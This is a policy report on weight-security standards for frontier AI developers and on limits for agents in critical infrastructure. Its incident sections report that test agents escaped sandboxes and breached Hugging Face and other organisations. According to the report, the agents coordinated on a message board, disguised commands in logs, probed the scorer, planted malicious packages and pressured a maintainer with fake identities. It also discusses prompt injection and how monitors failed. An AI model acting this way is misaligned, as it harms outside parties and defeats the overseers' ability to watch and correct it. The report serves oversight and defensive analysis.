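# Mandatory cybersecurity standards for frontier AI developers and limits on autonomous agents in critical infrastructure

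## Model weights, AI agents and critical infrastructure

Mandatory cybersecurity standards for frontier AI are legal rules, most of them still proposals, that would require frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models, to meet a minimum level of security. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and stop the AI systems they run from breaking into other people's computers. A companion proposal would bar autonomous AI from the systems that run essential services at organizations such as utilities, hospitals and banks, or allow it only under tight limits. As of early December 2026, most US federal duties of either kind are voluntary or in draft.

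### Why the weights matter

A present-day AI model is a network of simple calculating units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. During training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the mistakes and adjusts the weights. The result is a very large file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

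RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained in its study of weight security why a thief would target a model's weights file. Producing the file takes data, training methods and enormous computing power. The computing for GPT-4 took thousands of processor-years and reportedly cost $78 million, while for Google's Gemini Ultra it cost nearly $200 million. A thief avoids these costs, but he still needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which many employees know and which he might work out from the file itself. He also needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Those prices are two years old, but developing a model still costs far more than running one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch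 at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers cannot recall copies of a model's weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and by the time the owner notices, there may be several more copies. Bengio and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Hosting sites can remove such a model, which deters casual users, but people who saved it still have it. They can run it on their own machines with no link to the developer, who can't monitor how they use it, switch it off or make them install a fix. The same is true of a stolen model.

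Someone who steals a model's weights can also avoid or remove its safeguards. A developer that offers a model over the internet can filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for abuse, but these safeguards run on the developer's servers and don't protect a stolen copy. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo this. Researchers have tried to make weights resist such retraining, but the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) on fewer than 100 examples can reverse their techniques. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can work ten times better than adding defences afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

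The risk from a copied model depends on who gets it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so the risk lies mostly with well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring about open release but much less so about theft, since a group able to break into a frontier developer is probably well-resourced already.

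There is little public evidence that model weights have been stolen. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral, which had both shared them with outsiders. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. The case for guarding weights therefore rests on what a theft would make possible rather than on past thefts, although a covert theft by a state might well never become public.

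### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot gives text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent is the same kind of model, connected to software that carries out the model's requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. Suppose the objective is to find out why some invoices failed. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a database search. The surrounding program, or harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the job ends or somebody stops it. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that other systems accept from the agent, and network access determines which of those systems it can reach.

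An agent's authority is therefore whatever its credentials allow, which is often far more than the job needs. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a programmer wants a summary of the open issues in one code repository and gives the agent a common type of access token. The task needs two read-only tools, but the token gives the agent about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the programmer can reach. An agent can also gain authority from the environment where it runs. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), a cloud-hosted agent may inherit stored keys, the right to execute commands, routes into internal services, and the ability to alter shared data.

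Giving an agent more authority than it needs is dangerous mainly because of prompt injection. A model takes in instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can plant an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent may carry it out with its owner's credentials. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) singled out agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He suggested that no single agent should have all three in higher-risk uses, though this restriction would make agents somewhat less useful.

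Meserole, who heads the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, splits agent security into four layers: the model, the harness, the environment in which the agent runs, and its tools. The model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, but engineers can put fixed controls on the environment and the tools. This is probably the most useful fact about agents for anyone drafting a rule, because those controls can keep a bad command from reaching anything important even though nobody can promise that a model will never issue one.

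### Critical infrastructure, and the two networks of a water plant

US law applies the term critical infrastructure to systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government sorts them into 16 sectors:

- chemicals
- commercial facilities
- communications
- critical manufacturing
- dams
- the defence industrial base
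- emergency services
- energy
- financial services
- food and agriculture
- government services and facilities
- healthcare and public health
- information technology
- nuclear reactors, materials and waste
- transportation
- water and wastewater

The European Union relies on two laws from 2022. Its directive on the resilience of critical entities covers energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. The cybersecurity directive known as NIS2 covers largely the same sectors, adds companies that manage IT for other businesses, and has a second tier that includes postal services, waste management, chemicals, some manufacturing and research. The American and European lists overlap heavily but are not identical, so a ban on agents "in critical infrastructure" would apply to different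 operators (the utilities, hospitals, banks and agencies that run the infrastructure) in the US and the EU. Being on the US list does not by itself create any security duty.

An infrastructure operator usually has two kinds of computer systems. At a water plant, the office network, which is ordinary information technology (IT), handles bills, payroll and email. A separate set of machines, called operational technology (OT), treats the water. A sensor measures chlorine, a small industrial computer adjusts the dosing pump, and a screen in the control room shows an employee what is happening.

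In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with seven other agencies. The document uses a common scheme that divides an industrial site into levels, from sensors and pumps at level 0, through controllers and control-room systems, to the business network at levels 4 and 5. Language models typically work at the top levels, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while the lower levels use narrower predictive models. Much of the debate about agents in infrastructure is about how far down these levels they should be allowed to operate.

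OT is harder to defend than an office network. Much of it is old, and the agencies note that many sites rely on equipment without standard data formats or modern computing power. Plants buy controllers to last for decades, sometimes longer than the manufacturer issues updates. Engineers have to test each update first, because a small delay in a controller's response can upset the process, and installing it can mean stopping the pumps. So known flaws stay unpatched for years. Mistakes also have physical results that restoring a backup can't undo, such as water that has already left the plant with too much chlorine in it.

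### Three risks

Three separate things can go wrong, and a rule that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

The first is theft: someone copies the weights, strips the safeguards and uses the model elsewhere.

A person can also direct an agent against somebody else's systems. The attacker doesn't need to steal a model, because they can rent one or download an open-weight one. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents for reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft. He expects small water, energy and healthcare operators to suffer most, because agents make it worthwhile to attack targets that once didn't justify a skilled attacker's time.

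The last risk is overreach, where an agent exceeds its authority without an attacker directing it. *The new rules of cybersecurity* (Tyagi and Chandola, 2026) cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents got around limits on their internet access during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Risk | Rules for frontier developers (guard the weights, contain the agents) | Limits on agents in infrastructure |
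|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Direct answer | No effect on the theft |
| Attack by agent | Help where the attacker would otherwise use a stolen model | Little effect on an outsider's agent; real effect if the attacker hijacks the operator's own |
| Overreach | Direct answer for agents the developer runs | Direct answer for agents the operator runs |

In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director, argues for mandatory minimum security on agents in critical infrastructure, including human override, logging and isolation. Part of her evidence is a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. But the attackers controlled that agent, so none of her proposed requirements would have applied to it. Her example of a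 hospital agent that follows planted instructions supports her case better, because the hospital runs the agent and isolating it would limit the damage. The main remedies against outsiders' agents are ordinary network defence and developers' screening of their customers.

The US Department of Homeland Security uses different categories, which HSToday also sets out: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. These categories take the operator's point of view, so the theft of a model from a developer's data centre would be counted only when somebody used the model in an attack.

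### Guidance, standards, duties and licences

Proposals in this field use the word "standards" loosely, and the differences between kinds of rule decide who must do what, and when.

Guidance is official advice, such as the December 2025 principles on AI in OT, in which CISA and ASD's ACSC state that all actions taken under the document are voluntary. A technical standard is a specification exact enough for an assessor to check a product or company against it. ETSI, a European standards body, has published one with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. Companies follow one by choice, because a customer includes it in a contract, or because a law refers to it.

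In the last case the company has a legal duty to meet the standard, and a regulator can penalise it for falling short. Australia announced a regime of this type on 10 November. Frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, under a new regulator and with "significant penalties", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law or said which models it would cover.

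A licence requires a company to get permission before it acts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, the US executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It instead invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The case for checking first is strongest for model weights, because a fine can't recover them after a theft. The usual objection is that officials can't judge such systems well enough to grant or refuse permission. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of Cowbell, made a similar point to the magazine about government oversight in general, and suggested a public-private body funded by AI companies and backed by regulatory authority.

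Official guidance is not binding, but it will probably still shape the duty of care that companies owe, according to the commentary in National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026). After an accident, a court could ask why an operator ignored its own government's published advice.

### The two proposals and the camps

The first proposal would legally require frontier developers to meet a set standard for protecting model weights and containing their agents, usually expressed as a level on RAND's security scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. The second would bar operators from using AI agents on the systems that run essential services, or would allow only approved agents and uses, with write access granted rarely.

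One camp prefers voluntary commitments. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an accord in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord relies largely on voluntary steps such as using internal and external auditors. Trump calls for "self-policing" and regards the industry as critical to global competition.

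Supporters of binding standards answer that companies under commercial pressure should not set their own limits. Some care as much about who is bound by the standards as about whether they are binding. When the British government promised stronger safeguards, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans put no obligation on AI developers. She said that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims.

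A third camp wants prohibitions, but the ones now in the news mostly concern building AI. AP reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, and that a campaign group named Irreplaceable wants all frontier development to halt. A ban on certain uses is far narrower. It would forbid an agent to change the chlorine dose at a water plant, for instance, but would not restrict what developers build. The strictest form of the second proposal is a ban of this kind, so a person can support it without wanting to stop AI development.

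## What incidents and tests in 2026 showed

From July 2026, AI companies and government testers disclosed a series of cases in which agents broke into, or tried to break into, the computers of people who had nothing to do with the work. The best-documented cases happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent gets a hacking problem, usually to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they normally switch off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking work in the public version. The protection of outsiders then depends mainly on how well the test environment is isolated from other systems.

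### The breach of Hugging Face

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release, including one trained to be especially persistent and good at working with other agents. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. By late May some of those agents were doing both anyway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know that the agents had a message board.

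A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report that staff traced the alert to agents misusing an internal server, but advised that the run did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents' traffic had crashed the server. Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

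The next day agents were communicating again. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, later examined what followed and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

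Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and staff messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. They went from a single server to administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of linked machines) in less than 13 hours. They also edited a private code repository, but the change never reached the live product.

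Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent of unknown origin had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network started an investigation, and a day later the two companies found that they held records of the same stolen credentials. By then, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

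Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because the guardrails on US frontier models interfered with the work, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Blocking hacking requests more strictly can therefore also stop victims from investigating attacks.

Agents in a test attacked a company that had no part in it. OpenAI's main explanation is that they were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the operation gained them nothing.

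Both accounts trace the trouble to tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Other developers' tests could easily include such tasks too. Training the models to behave well only partly helped. Some agents read the board, described the hacking as unethical and left. One agent stopped because the target was outside its task, but resumed when another posted "GO".

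OpenAI used software to read models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting) and flag misconduct in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents given the instructions and harness of its public products attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. Both figures come from experiments OpenAI ran afterwards, partly with monitors it had improved by studying this incident, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards work. The alert of 27 June had already reached a person, so better detection would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run.

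The outside investigation is the best check on OpenAI's account, but it was limited. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the scope excluded both the earlier training incidents and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both may be right if they mean different logs, but a rule that requires developers to keep logs would have to specify records that the agent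 can't alter.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its old evaluation transcripts. It began on 23 July, suspended all cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three break-ins by 24 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

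The missing safeguard was basic. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and the instructions stated that Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access. Somebody had misconfigured the environment, and it did. The consequences went further than prying:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
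- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.

A fourth case turned up in August. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic had missed this in its July search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic ran it itself and relied on its own model for the review. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four cases.

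Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it called the cases closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as part of a simulation. To test that explanation, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the episode and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic now concludes that the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. In a simulated repeat of the episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

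Anthropic ran a new chain-of-thought monitor, the kind that OpenAI says would have caught its agents, over the old transcripts. It missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated, which counts against relying on this kind of monitor. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, however, and the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three cases that it studied in depth.

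### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident days later. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the activity came from a single agent.

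The worst attempt was a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. A Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project, then created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

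AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. The set-up supports his view, although OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that they could not. AISI says that nobody had specifically told the agents to leave real people on the internet alone, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary.

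The institute made the incident public on 4 August, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It found the problem much faster than the two companies had found theirs:

| Who ran the agents | When it happened | When they found it | When they told the public | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Reliable isolation; monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
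| Anthropic (three cases) | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Isolation, through a set-up error |
| Anthropic (fourth case) | January | August | September | Isolation, through a set-up error |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | Limits on internet access; live monitoring of the test |

AISI responded quickly because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the test machines, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic discovered its cases only by rereading old transcripts, after a competitor's announcement prompted a review.

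All three organisations stress that they ran the models without the safeguards on public versions, and that ordinary users are unlikely to see such behaviour. The cases are therefore weaker evidence for limits on the agents that an infrastructure operator might buy, such as a hospital's scheduling agent, which would normally have their safeguards on. They still support a duty to contain agents under test quite directly, because developers have to test models without safeguards and will go on doing so.

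Milder rule-breaking in these tests is common. AISI reported in July that every model it had tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Axios reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

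An AISI evaluation published on 28 September and run entirely in simulation found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra conducted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports, citing OpenAI's own documentation of the model, that Astra sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without receiving human approval. An approval step protects a system only if the software blocks the action until a person approves it. Socket, which sells software security tools, also complains that OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as far better behaved than its predecessor and left these results out.

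### How close agents have come to industrial systems

Evidence of what agents can do to a whole network, and to the equipment behind it, is more relevant to the proposal to limit them in critical infrastructure. AISI's main network test simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI recorded success in three of ten attempts and an average of 22 steps completed. A later appraisal in May reportedly raised the success rate to six in ten.

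In the same evaluation, a Mythos model reportedly completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in about three of ten attempts, becoming the first frontier model to do so. These figures come from Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*, a secondary source that marks them as provisional, so they deserve less weight than the network results. Even if confirmed, the result would show only that a model can put the steps of an attack together. Engineers at a real plant may notice an intruder and respond, and they can often run equipment by hand.

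Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, connected Claude to attack tools that they had partly written in advance and had it imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant, which the laboratory operates for CISA. They wanted to help engineers reconstruct known attacks and prepare for them. According to Anthropic, PNNL estimates that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. An attacker with the same tools could presumably save as much time, although building the tools took expertise.

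SecurityWeek describes a real intrusion at a water utility in which the attackers used Claude as an assistant. Without being asked, the model identified an interface close to the utility's operational technology (OT) as a priority target and directed two rounds of login attempts. All the attempts failed, and the attackers turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that they had reached any control system.

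None of the incidents above damaged physical equipment. An operator could reasonably object that the proposed limits would have prevented none of them, since no utility was running the agents. Supporters have no record of accidents to cite, so they have to argue from risks: agents sometimes exceed their instructions, they can now take over whole networks, and a mistake at a water plant is harder to reverse than one at a software company. These risks are a sensible basis for precaution.

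### Theft and leaks

There is even less evidence about stolen weights. The public record contained no confirmed thefts before 2026, and that year's break-ins added none, because the agents were trying to complete or cheat on tests rather than steal models.

In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They got in through a third-party contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its internal systems had been compromised, according to press reports relayed in spbavarva's *Unauthorized Group Claimed to Have Gained Access to Anthropic's Restricted Mythos*. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than copying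 it, because the developer can cut off an account. But a security standard that covered only the developer's own staff and buildings would not have applied to the contractor.

The Hugging Face affair is indirect evidence about the risk of model weight theft. Agents took private code from one AI company and gained administrator access to a research cluster at another, where they reached credentials for its store of cloud secrets. OpenAI's responses included moving the weights of the research models involved into restricted storage. A human spy with the same access would have been well placed to look for weights. The spy might not have got them, but the episode makes it harder to assume that frontier developers' internal networks can keep out a skilled and patient attacker.

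How much the theft of a model's weights would matter depends partly on what attackers can already download. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Critics of costly weight security can reasonably argue that it delays free public access to similar hacking ability by less than a year. But defenders need those months to find and patch the flaws that a new model can exploit, and a thief inside a developer's network might take an unreleased model, which would give the thief a longer lead.

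## Security levels and how high to set them

A law that requires frontier developers to protect model weights has to specify the level of protection, because no defence stops every attacker, and stronger defences cost more and slow research. The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 study and grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it should keep out.

### RAND's five levels

RAND first sorted attackers into five groups, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), according to how many people work on an attack, for how long and with how much money. Each security level should stop the group with the same number, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report, kept the same groups and figures.

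| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication for staff |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
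| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network |

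The SL5 attacker has a large budget, experts who are years ahead of published research, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND warns against judging state attackers by the price of a single break-in, because they can reuse tools they paid for long ago. The most capable states can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. Choosing between SL4 and SL5 therefore means guessing whether a frontier developer would be one of those targets.

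To assign measures to levels, RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each group of attackers, from 1 to 5. If a method scored above 1 for a group, RAND added the defence against it to that group's level. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker groups and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may not have considered them. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation.

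A company that fully meets a security level can still have its model stolen. SL4 means that a system can "likely" stop "most" standard state operations, and RAND's scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds. A determined state can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

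The upper levels are also the least settled. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It also said its lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so if a law only required "SL4", someone would still have to write the standard.

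Developers may not consistently meet the lower levels either. *Security*, an undated talk hosted by FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2 forbids. This is one person's account, but it is a reason to check whether developers meet the lower levels before debating SL5.

The attacker groups may need revising, because RAND measured them in human staff. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme to reach the top level, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. If agents can do the work of a dozen hackers, a small gang using them belongs in a higher group than its headcount suggests. A rule that specifies which attackers a developer must withstand would tighten as those attackers improve, so it would not go out of date as a fixed list of measures would.

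### Turning a level into a rule

Anthropic built its original safety policy on if-then commitments. If a model passes a certain level of ability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights. A law could work the same way. It would have to define the ability and the test for it, the security level it requires, and what happens if the company's security isn't ready.

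Whoever steals a model that can automate AI research can use it to develop better models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats a model as having this ability if it passes either of two tests.

The first is whether models could fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers for at most five times what those employees cost. If the employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would pass.

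The second is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years at that pace give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled in speed when a single year brings a gain of about 81 times.

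Both tests require judgment, and at present the company itself judges whether a model could replace a whole staff or whether automation explains a year of faster progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a legal rule would need an outside body to approve the change.

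If the model passes, Anthropic says the developer should be able to argue convincingly that stealing the model's weights would not make even groups backed by top-tier states much more able to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security of roughly SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a preliminary draft, goes one level higher, calling a company approaching fully automated AI research "a primary use case for SL5". Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier developers.

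SL5 looks like the more consistent answer. By RAND's definitions, SL4 stops a state's standard operations, but a model that can do AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic leaves itself some flexibility by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. If those attackers include a top-tier state, Anthropic's goal seems to require SL5.

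The argument for stopping at SL4 is practical. The task force's draft puts covered models on a network with no external connections, which suits a model that a company uses only for its own research but not one it sells over the internet. RAND said that selling a model this way at SL5 needed more research. Developers today depend on customers, though this conflict with security may ease, since Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to become a growing share of a frontier model's value.

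Timing is also a problem. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and chips with the right protections take years to plan, and the draft notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The security could easily arrive after the ability it was meant to protect. A rule that took effect only once a model passed the test would then require security that no company could provide, and the company's only lawful option would be to stop.

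A better rule would start earlier. It could require SL3 of every frontier developer now and SL4 at a warning threshold well short of full automation. Developers would also start work on the slow parts of SL5 before any model requires that level. Anthropic accepts in its policy that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may make sense, and RAND advises companies in a hurry to begin the slow items alongside the basics. The main drawback is that some of the preparation may prove unnecessary.

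### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out an unusually firm public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

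In the current version, 3.4, the recommendations for the industry and Anthropic's own plans can differ widely. For automated AI research, the industry recommendation is roughly SL4, along with controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold gives no RAND level. Instead, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, central logs of all critical development work, and risk reports that outsiders review. For models that could stand in for scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, the industry recommendation is again about SL4, while Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already has.

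Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is reasonable for pausing but weaker for weight security, since keeping a dangerous model away from thieves helps regardless of what other companies do. But a thief who can't get one company's model may take a similar one from a rival with poorer defences, which no single company can prevent. On this point Anthropic's reasoning supports a binding minimum for all developers, and its policy says that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its recommendations.

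Critics think the policy now binds Anthropic to very little. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. He also argued that Anthropic should aim to meet the standard it recommends to others, at least while it is ahead. Anthropic says its safety roadmap contains public goals rather than hard commitments.

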